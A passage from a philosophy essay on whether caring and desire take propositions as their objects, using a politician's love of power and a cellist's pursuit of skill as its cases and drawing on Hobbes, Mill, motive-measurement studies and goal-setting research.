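Darwall makes a similar point about benefit. Some of what he tries to provide for his children may help them only decades after his death, when little could benefit him. Raising children can also be among the most satisfying things in a parent's life, but he thinks this is partly because the parent appreciates the child's worth, so the satisfaction depends on her caring about something other than satisfaction.

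### Caring for the length of a game

Frankfurt's claim that caring takes time seems right for a parent but fits less easily with games. In *Who cares about winning?*, Baron-Schmitt imagines Ginger playing chess against Milo with nothing at stake. Ginger calculates as many moves ahead as she can and begins to sweat. She appears to care very much about winning, yet a few hours later she can't remember who won. She has hardly invested herself in the result over time, and it never seems to become important to her in the way Frankfurt's account requires. So either Frankfurt is wrong about caring or Ginger doesn't care about winning.

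Her apparent caring is also hard to justify. One possible justification is that difficult achievements are good in themselves, and checkmate would be one. But Daniel, who is watching the Dallas Cowboys on television, gets just as worked up and won't have achieved anything if they win. People get excited about bingo too, which requires no skill. Another suggestion is that Ginger cares because caring makes the game more fun. Baron-Schmitt replies that this could only be a reason to make herself care. If a billionaire promised you a fortune for caring deeply about whether the number of blades of grass on your lawn was prime, you might take a pill to make yourself care, but you couldn't care about the number *for the reason* that it would make you rich.

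He concludes that Ginger doesn't care about winning. Following Kendall Walton's work on fiction, he says she imagines that winning matters, and imagining it produces feelings much like those of caring, which he calls quasi-caring. In the same way, someone who imagines being trapped in a dark cave can start to sweat without believing that she is trapped. As evidence, he points out that if Milo were losing, he could spoil the game by remarking that the result doesn't matter. Ginger already knows that it doesn't, so the remark must disturb something other than her beliefs.

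Frankfurt's defenders can welcome this conclusion, but they shouldn't rest it on how long Ginger's excitement lasts. A parent's concern about a fever may last no longer than a game of chess. Baron-Schmitt mentions someone crossing a desert who cares desperately about finding water and gives it no thought after drinking. How easily the concern would disappear seems to matter more. An interesting headline on her phone could end Ginger's excitement, but it wouldn't distract a thirsty man from looking for water. The parent's concern also depends on her caring about her daughter, which will outlast it.

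So Frankfurt's requirement needs adjusting for caring that something be the case. Such a concern can be brief, provided that it either would persist until the matter was settled or is part of a longer involvement. His original requirement is more plausible for caring about a person or thing.

Someone might object that Ginger does care, for an hour, about something she knows is trivial. Ordinary speech allows this, and Baron-Schmitt relies on the disputable claim that people care only about what they believe matters. His clearest case is Samuel, who sits down next to Daniel, gets caught up in the game and would scoff at the idea of doing anything to help the Cowboys. Ginger, by contrast, is trying hard to win, and Baron-Schmitt accepts that checkmate is one of her ends in the ordinary sense. If he is right about her, a person can put all her energy into a propositional objective without caring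 whether she achieves it.

### Whether anyone can care about power or skill

In a broad sense, we care about anything we value. Darwall's example is a man who cares intensely about whether his shirts are ironed. He doesn't want them ironed for the shirts' sake, and he may not want it for anyone's sake. The politician cares about power in this broad sense, and the cellist cares about skill.

It is much less clear that people can care about power or skill as a parent cares about her daughter. Power has no welfare, so nobody acts for its benefit. When people say they do things "for the sake of power", they mean that they do them to get or keep it. Nebel's treatment of pleasure is a good model. He holds that pleasure is good for its own sake, since it is worth wanting as an end and not merely as a means. But pleasure has no good of its own that is worth caring about, and it matters for the sake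 of whoever feels it. Likewise, a cellist can want skill as an end without wanting anything for skill's sake.

Seidman's account is more permissive, because a person can attend to a thing and respond to reasons connected with it even if the thing has no welfare. He accepts that someone who hates racism cares about racism. A constitutional lawyer could care about power in this way. She notices who has it, worries when one office acquires too much of it, and may want none for herself. The politician need not care about power in this way, and may have no interest in how it is distributed in other cities.

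#### The cellist

Music is a better candidate than skill. Darwall suggests that if we can sensibly care about a species or a natural place for its own sake, then things can be good or bad for it. Perhaps the same goes for a musical tradition, which can flourish or die out. He also describes listening with full attention to a moving performance of Samuel Barber's *Knoxville: Summer of 1915*. The listener benefits, but she appreciates the beauty of the music, and its worth doesn't consist in being good for her.

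A cellist who cares about music is glad when a rival plays a suite better than she can, and upset when the town's music school closes. A cellist who cares only that she herself is skilled has no reason for either response, and the rival's success may even upset her. If both injured a hand and could never play again, the cellist who cared only about her own skill would be left with a desire that nothing could satisfy. The one who cared about music would find new things to want, such as that her pupils learn to listen to one another, or that someone record a neglected sonata. Her desires would change, but she would still care about music, so the argument about the child applies to her as well.

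The cellist may also care about skilled playing, whoever does it, which is different from wanting to be the one who plays. Wonderly's example of attachment to an activity is Riley, a runner who doesn't feel "quite together" when he misses his morning run. No other exercise will do, and watching other people run presumably wouldn't help either. If the cellist is like Riley, an injury that stopped her playing would take away something she needs, even if she could still listen to plenty of music.

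Her afternoons with the pianist suggest that she cares about music and is probably attached to playing it. Her wish to be more skilled seems to come from these attitudes. That wish is a concern about herself. We can state it with propositions about how well she plays, but they wouldn't explain why she minds about the music school.

#### The politician

By the same test, the politician doesn't care about power in the way that she cares about music. If he did, he would be pleased to see the mayor's office grow stronger under a rival, but he isn't, because he wants the power himself. His concern is that he have more of it. He may also be attached to it, if being out of office makes him feel helpless and unlike himself.

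He may also care about other things. If he wants power in order to lower rents, he may care about the tenants, who do have a welfare. He should then be relieved if a rival lowers the rents first. He may also care about the office of mayor, and refuse to corrupt it even when corrupting it would keep him in the job.

The retired politician who still loves power is more puzzling. Wonderly and Jaworska (2024), in *Love and Caring*, call it largely uncontroversial that loving a person or an object involves caring about it. If that means caring about it for its own sake, and if we can care in this way only about things that can fare well or badly, then he can't love power as a parent loves a child. He may love it as people love chocolate, or he may instead love political life, which he can wish well now that he has left it.

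## How these ends explain behaviour

When a politician leaves his home town for the capital, "he wanted power" seems to explain why he went. Sinhababu argues in *Advantages of Propositionalism* (2015) that such explanations work only because listeners fill in what the noun leaves out. If he is right, a desire whose whole content was a thing or a property couldn't explain why anyone does one thing rather than another.

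### What "wants an apple" leaves out

Zsofia wants an apple. We assume that she wants to eat it, but Morton, in *From Tracking Relations to Propositional Attitudes*, points out that she may want to paint it or feed it to her cat. What she will do depends on which she wants. A wax apple would suit her if she wants to paint it but not if she is hungry.

Sinhababu gives the example of Jenny, who wants chocolate, a diamond necklace and a goldfish. Given the chance, she will eat the chocolate, wear the necklace and keep the goldfish in her aquarium. Someone who knew only that she wants these three things would have no reason to expect her to wear the necklace rather than the chocolate. Sinhababu thinks that a desire should explain what people are motivated to do, what pleases them and what holds their attention, and all of these depend on what Jenny wants to do with each thing.

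The same gap appears when we try to combine a desire with a belief. Mr Xi's desire and belief explained his walk to the fridge because both concerned the proposition that he has a drink. But if the content of Zsofia's desire is just an apple, her belief that climbing the tree would put an apple in her hand doesn't yet give her a reason to climb. We have to add that she wants an apple to be in her hand, and the content of that desire is a proposition.

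Sinhababu also argues that identifying desires by nouns gives the wrong results about who wants the same thing. Jenny wants to make love to Johnny Depp, and Charles, a cannibal, wants to eat him. Each of them desires Johnny Depp, but it would be bizarre to say that they have the same desire. An objectualist might say that they have the same desire for different reasons. Sinhababu replies that the difference between their reasons must come from a difference in their minds, and the obvious candidate is that Jenny wants one proposition to be true and Charles wants another to be true.

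David Lewis gave a more general reason for treating all these cases alike. In *Attitudes de dicto and de se* he grants that, going by grammar, people seem to want many kinds of objects, such as a cat but no particular cat, winter, to shovel snow, or that mankind should someday inhabit at least five planets. But he suggests that the variety may lie only in our elliptical ways of speaking. If attitudes have objects of one kind, it is easier to say how they support and conflict with one another, as when someone's belief that it won't snow dashes her hope that it will. Lewis himself chose properties rather than propositions as the uniform objects. His argument is a good reason to give belief and desire the same kind of content, since they have to work together whenever anyone acts. It is a weaker reason to do the same for liking or love, unless those attitudes have to work with beliefs in the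 same way.

An objectualist could try to put the missing relation in the attitude instead of the content. Jenny would then have a desire-to-eat towards chocolate and a desire-to-wear towards the necklace. Sinhababu objects that this multiplies kinds of attitude without limit, whereas everyone already needs propositions to explain belief. The proposal also doesn't explain why these two attitudes are so similar. Both move people to act and make it pleasant to imagine getting what they want. Dividing belief in the same way would be worse. The belief that superglue dissolves in acetone would become either an attitude to superglue or a different attitude to acetone, though it is one belief.

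These objections are convincing, but a desire can specify a relation without specifying a proposition. If Zsofia wants *to eat an apple*, we know that she will bite it and not paint it, yet "to eat an apple" is neither true nor false. Talbot Brewer thinks that translating such infinitives into clauses loses something, because a desire to go fishing might present fishing as good because of the trout, the mountains or the wading. Sinhababu answers that either view must explain this with a further desire, such as a desire to catch a trout. This reply shows only that clauses do as well as infinitives, so his argument counts against desires whose contents are bare things but doesn't decide between "that she eat an apple" and "to eat an apple".

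His argument is also weaker for power than for apples. People eat, paint and throw apples, but a politician who wants power normally can only want to have it, so adding "have" to "he wants power" barely narrows down what he will do. We would like to know how much power he wants and over what, but "that he have power" specifies this no better than "power" does. Grzankowski raises a similar problem for the propositions about Depp. Charles might not be satisfied if he ate Depp covered in wasabi, so "that he eat Depp" isn't quite what he wants either.

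### Grzankowski's reply

In *Limits of Propositionalism*, Grzankowski concedes that all desires may well be propositional if the role of desire is to motivate people and determine when they are satisfied. He instead defends non-propositional contents for fearing, liking, loving and hating, though he holds that these attitudes also have propositional instances. For example, someone can like Sally and also like that Sally is in town this week.

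Grzankowski accepts all the propositional attitudes that Sinhababu does, so he can use them wherever an explanation needs them. Sinhababu therefore has to show that Grzankowski's additional attitudes don't help explain behaviour. Grzankowski thinks ordinary explanations show that they do. For example, Lex Luthor stays away from the Fortress of Solitude because he fears Superman and suspects that Superman is there. Bill goes to the bar because he loves John, who will be there, and John goes because he hates Bill and needs to have a word with him.

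Sinhababu would treat "he fears Superman" as shorthand for a longer sentence with a that-clause. Grzankowski has a general argument against any such paraphrase. "Sally wants a sloop" can be true when there is no particular sloop that she wants. But if Bill fears a man, there must be a particular man whom he fears. Yet that-clauses always seem to allow a reading that involves no particular person or thing. Jones can fear that a disease will kill him without having any disease in mind. So if "Bill fears a man" were short for "Bill fears that a man will hurt him", it should also have a reading that doesn't require a particular man, but it has none.

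This is good evidence that the two sentences aren't equivalent. A propositionalist could stipulate that the longer sentence always begins "there is a man such that Bill fears that he…", which would exclude the unwanted reading, but she would then have to explain why the language allows only that order after "fear" and both orders after "want". It would be simpler for her to stop trying to translate the sentence and claim only that Bill fears the man because he has certain fears, beliefs and desires about that man in particular. Grzankowski admits that his argument doesn't rule this out. The argument also doesn't bear directly on the love of power, since "he loves power" contains no phrase like "a man" that could have two readings.

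He returns to an earlier objection and uses it against the weaker claim. The objection is that "I fear them" would explain nothing if the fear consisted in the attitude it is supposed to explain. He now thinks we can construct such a case for any propositional attitude someone proposes. But if "I fear them" explains today's fear by placing it in a lasting pattern, as "he's a smoker" explains a craving, none of these cases will be decisive.

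They also disagree about whether Jenny and Charles like the same thing if both like Depp. Sinhababu says they don't, and gives a similar case in which Tim likes to taste chocolate and Lou likes to look at it. Grzankowski sees nothing wrong with concluding that Tim and Lou both like chocolate and so like the same thing. He can explain our reluctance to say so, because in another sense Tim likes tasting it and Lou doesn't. Grzankowski's view is more plausible, since we say that two people like the same thing before finding out that they like it for different uses.

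Sinhababu's best example of an attitude other than desire is the fear felt by Adam, who is innately afraid of snakes but has never met one. Adam would grow more frightened as a snake came closer, but not if it coiled into the shape of a "d", the second letter of his name. Sinhababu concludes that the object of Adam's fear is being near snakes, because otherwise we couldn't explain why one relation to a snake frightens him and the other doesn't.

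But nearness matters to almost everyone who is afraid of anything, whether it is a snake, a dog or a man with a knife. We can therefore explain Adam's sensitivity to distance by what fear is like in general, and keep snakes as the object of his fear. This explanation requires only one kind of attitude, so Sinhababu's complaint about multiplying attitudes doesn't apply. Desire is different, because there is no single relation that everyone wants to have to everything they desire.

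Morton's account of fear supports this answer. In his example, Toby is afraid of a small spider on the floor, so he puts on his hat and holds it down. We can say he fears that the spider will jump on his head. Morton explains this as a kind of tracking, in which Toby picks actions that would protect him if the spider jumped, and would pick different ones if it threatened him in some other way. The that-clause then summarises how Toby's relation to the spider guides what he does. Morton doesn't claim that this is how people historically came to talk about propositional attitudes, and he is unsure how many beliefs the approach can cover.

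### Missing, mourning and loving

Some attitudes seem to contain propositions even though we report them with nouns. For example, a woman can't miss Athens while she believes she is there. Sinhababu suggests that missing Athens consists in believing that one has left it and having an unsatisfied desire to be there, though one may also have stronger desires to stay away. He takes mourning a brother to be sadness that the brother is dead, which distinguishes it from sadness that the brother stole one's toys.

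Both analyses, as they stand, include cases they should exclude. An engineer who has left Athens and needs to be back by Friday to sign a contract has the right belief and an unsatisfied desire, but she needn't miss the place. A man may be sad that his brother is dead, but only because he now has to run the family shop. Sinhababu could require that the engineer want to be in Athens for its own sake, and that the man be sad for his brother's sake. A propositionalist can easily make the first addition, but the second requires the man to be sad *for* his brother, and it isn't obvious how to express that in a clause.

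Sinhababu is still right that missing and mourning essentially involve some fact, such as that one's brother has died. His opponents could accept this and say that mourning is love for the brother together with knowledge of his death. On their account, only the knowledge would have a proposition as its content, so the dispute would depend on whether love has one too.

Sinhababu thinks love may be a rich collection of attitudes, such as wanting, not merely as a means, that the loved person be happy and not be destroyed. He doesn't analyse love, and he takes the difficulty of listing these attitudes as a sign that love is complicated. He thinks it hasty to treat love as a counterexample until objectualists explain how lovers think, feel and act. It is fair to ask for that explanation, but he doesn't give one either, and a collection of desires doesn't by itself explain why a parent's concerns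 for her child keep changing while her love stays the same.

### Thagard and the science of desire

Thagard's *Desires Are Not Propositional Attitudes* (2006) defends objectualism about desire in reply to Timothy Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire*, which assumes that desires are propositional attitudes. One of his points is that only a non-native speaker would paraphrase "Andrew wants a beer" as "Andrew wants that he should have a beer". Atheist Ethicist's blog post *Desires and Ordinary Language* (2010) replies that an awkward sentence can still express the right theory, and that what matters is whether the two sentences predict different behaviour.

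Thagard relies more on psychology and neuroscience. In Sinhababu's account of the argument, a rat that desired *that it have food* would need to represent itself and the relation of having. Most mammals show no sign of recognising themselves in mirrors, which Thagard takes as evidence that they can't represent themselves. He thinks they can't represent abstract relations such as causation either. So, on his view, the rat simply desires food. Human hunger is presumably much like a rat's, and Thagard concludes that human desires are usually for things too.

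Schroeder and Sinhababu answer that Thagard asks for too much. On their view, a dog's desire has the content *that it eat the meat* if something in the dog makes it try to eat the meat rather than mate with it or put it in another dog's mouth. The dog doesn't need to have a concept of eating or pass a mirror test.

The answer succeeds against Thagard. But if the that-clause only describes the behaviour that some state of the dog produces, we can't infer from the clause that anything inside the dog has the structure of a sentence. Propositionalism about desire would then be true, but we would learn rather little from it about how minds work. In any case, Thagard's premises don't apply to the politician, who can recognise himself in a mirror and has some idea of what it is to have power over a budget. At most they would show that he has some simpler desires, such as hunger.

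Peter Carruthers has a newer argument from the science of emotion. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he summarises a view on which someone who considers doing something imagines the outcome, and valuation networks in her brain respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of how she represents the outcome. A desire is therefore a representation of an action or outcome with an amount of pleasure built into it, and Carruthers concludes that desires aren't propositional attitudes. He also thinks that desires can be correct or incorrect, as beliefs can, because the pleasure represents how good the outcome would be for the organism, and that only the resulting intention aims to make the world match its content.

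Even if Carruthers is right, his account gives objectualists little help. Zsofia's pleasure is attached to the thought of eating an apple, not just to an apple, so the relation Sinhababu asked for remains. The pleasure comes in amounts, but that is a fact about how strongly she wants something. A man could take enormous pleasure in the thought of winning a particular election, even though winning it is not an end that comes in degrees. Lycan has different doubts, and his conclusion in *In What Sense is Desire a Propositional Attitude?* seems sensible. He agrees that the content of desire works differently from the content of belief in several important ways, but he doesn't think we should express this by denying that desire is propositional.

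Carruthers also claims, in *Explaining our Actions* (2025), that the ordinary notion of desire conflates affective desires, which contain pleasure, with the goals that people have decided on. A politician may enjoy the thought of people doing as he says and may also have decided to become transport minister. We say he "wants" both, but the two states needn't lead to the same behaviour.

### What each explanation predicts

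Suppose the politician has gone into national politics and is trying to become transport minister. One observer says that he wants to be minister for its own sake, and another says that he wants power and sees the ministry as a way to get it. Until he succeeds or fails, they may make the same predictions, such as that he will give speeches about railways and try to charm the prime minister. Their predictions diverge once having the office and having power no longer go together.

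A third explanation is that he wants his power to be as great as possible. The table shows what we would expect if each desire were his main motive.

| What happens | He wants to become minister | He wants power | He wants his power to be as great as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prime minister appoints him | He has what he wanted, and this desire gives him nothing more to do | He uses the post to gain influence, though he may at some point be content | He looks for more influence as long as there is more to get |
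| Before the appointment, a friend offers him control of a large state bank instead | He declines | He is seriously interested | He accepts if it would give him more power |
| Parliament moves the ministry's budget and staff elsewhere | He wants the post as much as before | He loses interest in the post | He loses interest in the post if he can get more power elsewhere |

Feelings and attention, as well as actions, are evidence of what a person wants. In his dissertation, *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2008) holds that a desire causes pleasure when its satisfaction comes to seem more likely and displeasure when it comes to seem less likely. He also holds that a desire directs attention to things one associates with what one wants. So if the new minister wanted power, he should be alarmed to read that the treasury will take over his budget. If he wanted only to become minister,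 he may hardly notice the article.

None of these observations is conclusive on its own, because he has other desires. He might turn down the bank because he would have to move house, or cling to a ministry without a budget because resigning would embarrass him. But if he loses interest in one post after another as soon as it loses its influence, these become poor explanations. We can then reasonably say that he wanted power all along and adopted each post as an objective for the sake of power.

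The difference between wanting power and wanting as much of it as possible is harder to observe. Suppose the minister is doing well and a colleague offers him a seat on one more committee, which would take none of his time. If he wants power, the offer will have some appeal, but he can decline it because he is content with what he has. If he wants as much power as possible, contentment can't be his reason for declining, and some other desire must be holding him back. With that aim, he will stop seeking more power only when something else matters more to him or there is no more to be had.

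We can't tell from either explanation whether he would gamble a safe ministry on a chance of becoming prime minister. That depends on his utility function, as with the cellist's two plans.

Specific desires help explain what a man did on a particular day. "He wanted to become minister" explains why he flattered the prime minister rather than the director of the bank, but "he wanted power" doesn't. His desire for power, however, explains why he wanted to become minister and why he later stopped wanting the post. A good account of his career will probably use both desires.

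This comparison gives us evidence about how definite his end is, but not about whether its content is a proposition. "He wants it to be the case that he has power, and more rather than less" predicts the same behaviour as "he wants power" in all three situations. Atheist Ethicist asks whether any observation could distinguish "Andrew wants a beer" from "Andrew desires that he is drinking a beer". It seems that none could distinguish wanting power from its most careful paraphrase. If so, neither Sinhababu, who favours the paraphrase, nor objectualists, who favour the noun, can cite behaviour as support in this case.

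A behavioural notion of wanting can't settle the matter either. Nate Soares, who writes about the risks of AI, proposes that an AI system wants something "in the behaviorist sense" if it keeps reorienting towards some target no matter what obstacles it meets. He defines wanting by the outcomes a system steers towards, so to apply his test to a system that seeks power, we would first have to say which outcomes count as its having more power.

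### How power becomes an end

In chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defines a man's power as his present means to obtain some future apparent good, which makes power look like only a means. Yet in chapter 11 he attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death".

Hobbes's explanation for this is that even a man who could be content with moderate power can't secure what he has, and the means to live well, without acquiring more. His neighbours are in the same position, so when one of them becomes stronger, the others become less safe. That is why kings, whose power is the greatest, try to secure it by laws at home and wars abroad. Similarly, the minister who already has a good budget may want a seat on another committee because a rival will otherwise get it and use it to take the budget away.

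John Stuart Mill gives a quite different explanation in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). Money is worth only what it buys, he says, yet many people come to desire it for itself, and their desire to possess it is often stronger than their desire to use it. He thinks the same is true of power and fame, except that these also give some immediate pleasure. People first want power because it helps them get other things they want, and they come to associate it with those things so strongly that they want power itself. Mill says that having power then becomes part of their happiness rather than a means to it.

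We could tell a politician of Hobbes's kind from one of Mill's if we could make his position completely secure. Suppose a new constitution guaranteed him his present influence, and everything it gets him, for life. Hobbes's politician, who sought more power only to protect what he had, should then stop seeking it. The guarantee would give Mill's politician, who had come to want power for itself, no reason to stop, though he might be content anyway. Real politicians never get such a guarantee, so their behaviour usually fits both explanations.

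Mill's account also shows how someone could acquire a new end without reasoning his way to it. In the dissertation, Sinhababu defends the principle that reasoning can change a person's desires only if one of its premises is a desire. The reasoning of Hobbes's man fits this principle because he starts from a desire to live well, believes he needs more power to do so, and so comes to want more power. Mill's man acquires his new desire by association rather than by reasoning, so it doesn't conflict with the principle.

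Hobbes and Mill both treat power as an end that can be put into a clause. Hobbes's man wants it to be the case that he goes on living well. Mill says that people want to *possess* money, and possession is the relation that the hidden-clause analysis adds. Both philosophers explain why people go on seeking power when they already have a good deal of it. On Hobbes's account, security always requires more power than one has, so the pursuit has no natural stopping point. On Mill's account, it can have one, since someone for whom power is part of happiness may still be content with a moderate amount.

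### Measuring the motive for power

In the middle of the twentieth century, the psychologist David McClelland and his colleagues began to measure motives without asking people what they wanted. They showed people a few ambiguous pictures, such as two people talking in an office, and gave them about five minutes to write a story about each. Trained scorers then counted certain kinds of imagery. For achievement, they looked for concern with a standard of excellence, as when a character wants to invent a better engine or is ashamed of bad work. For power, they looked for concern with having an impact on others. McClelland's student David Winter developed a scoring system in which this includes controlling, persuading or impressing people, and giving them help they didn't ask for.

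Researchers chose the categories by experiment. In the 1950s, for instance, Joseph Veroff collected stories from candidates in student elections who were waiting for the votes to be counted, and compared them with other students' stories. Winter later showed students a film of John F. Kennedy's inauguration. Imagery that became more common in such situations went into the scoring system for power.

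People's story scores are only weakly related to what they say about themselves. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Martin Köllner and Oliver Schultheiss found an average correlation of about 0.13 between story scores and questionnaires for the same motive, and only about 0.04 for power. McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger had argued in 1989 that the two methods measure different things. In their view, story scores predict what people do spontaneously over long periods, while questionnaires predict how they will respond when a situation makes clear what others expect of them.

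McClelland and Richard Boyatzis found in 1982 that managers at the American telephone company AT&T tended to have risen further after eight and sixteen years if their early stories had combined a high concern with power, a lower concern with friendship and signs of self-restraint. This did not hold for managers in technical jobs. For achievement, William Spangler's 1992 meta-analysis found that story scores predicted outcomes slightly better than questionnaires did, especially when the task was rewarding in itself. The average correlations were small for both measures, at roughly 0.2 or below. A correlation of 0.2 means that the score accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the outcome, which is too little to predict one person's career.

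Critics have long doubted that the method is reliable. In 1972 Doris Entwisle pointed out that a person's scores on different pictures barely agree, with internal consistency rarely above 0.3 to 0.4. John Atkinson answered that people who have just written a story about achievement may write about something else next, even if their underlying motive is stable. Winter and Abigail Stewart found that people's scores were more stable over time if the researchers told them not to worry whether their new stories resembled the old ones. These answers explain some of the inconsistency, but they make the theory harder to refute, since both similar and dissimilar stories can count as signs of a stable motive.

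Scoring by hand is slow, which has kept many studies small. In 2025 August Nilsson and colleagues reported that language models trained on expert-scored sentences agreed closely with human scorers. The models' scores also reproduced the results of two classic experiments in which researchers aroused a motive in people before they wrote. This is good evidence about the scoring, but it doesn't show that the scores predict what people do years later.

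The research supports explaining behaviour by lasting concerns with power and achievement as well as by definite objectives. It also counts against the idea that a person's end is whatever she would state if asked. But when a character in a story tries to impress his boss, a scorer records the same thing whether the writer's motive has power as its content or the proposition that she has an impact on others. The researchers' phrase "concern with having impact" can be turned into a clause as easily as "wants power".

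### "Do your best" and specific goals

Other experiments compare people who have a definite target with people who have only a general aim. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed several decades of this research and found that people with a specific and difficult goal consistently performed better than people told to "do your best". In the meta-analyses they cite, the average difference was between 0.42 and 0.80 standard deviations, which means that a typical person with such a goal did better than about 66 to 79 per cent of those told to do their best.

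In a 1975 field study, Latham and James Baldes looked at drivers who carried logs to a mill. When told to do their best, the drivers loaded their trucks to about 60 per cent of the legal limit. The researchers then gave them a goal of 94 per cent, and within months they were loading about 90 per cent. The usual explanation is that "do your best" lets people count many performances as their best, whereas a driver with a target of 94 per cent can see that 60 is not enough.

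Specific targets help less on complicated tasks, and they can harm performance while people are still learning. Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman found in 1989 that trainees on an air-traffic-control simulation did worse if they had a performance goal early on, apparently because it took attention away from learning the task. In later experiments, people learning a complicated task often did better with a specific goal about what to learn, such as discovering a certain number of strategies. It would therefore make sense for a cellist who pursues skill to work on getting one shift clean this week, but it might be a mistake for her to begin by aiming for a particular exam mark.

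These experiments compare a vague proposition with a precise one, since "that I do my best" is a clause too. They therefore don't test propositional objectives against non-propositional ends. The researchers also assigned most of the goals, and someone who tries to load 94 per cent because the company told her to may not care about full trucks. The cellist could use the same weekly targets whether her ultimate end is skill or that she play as well as she can.
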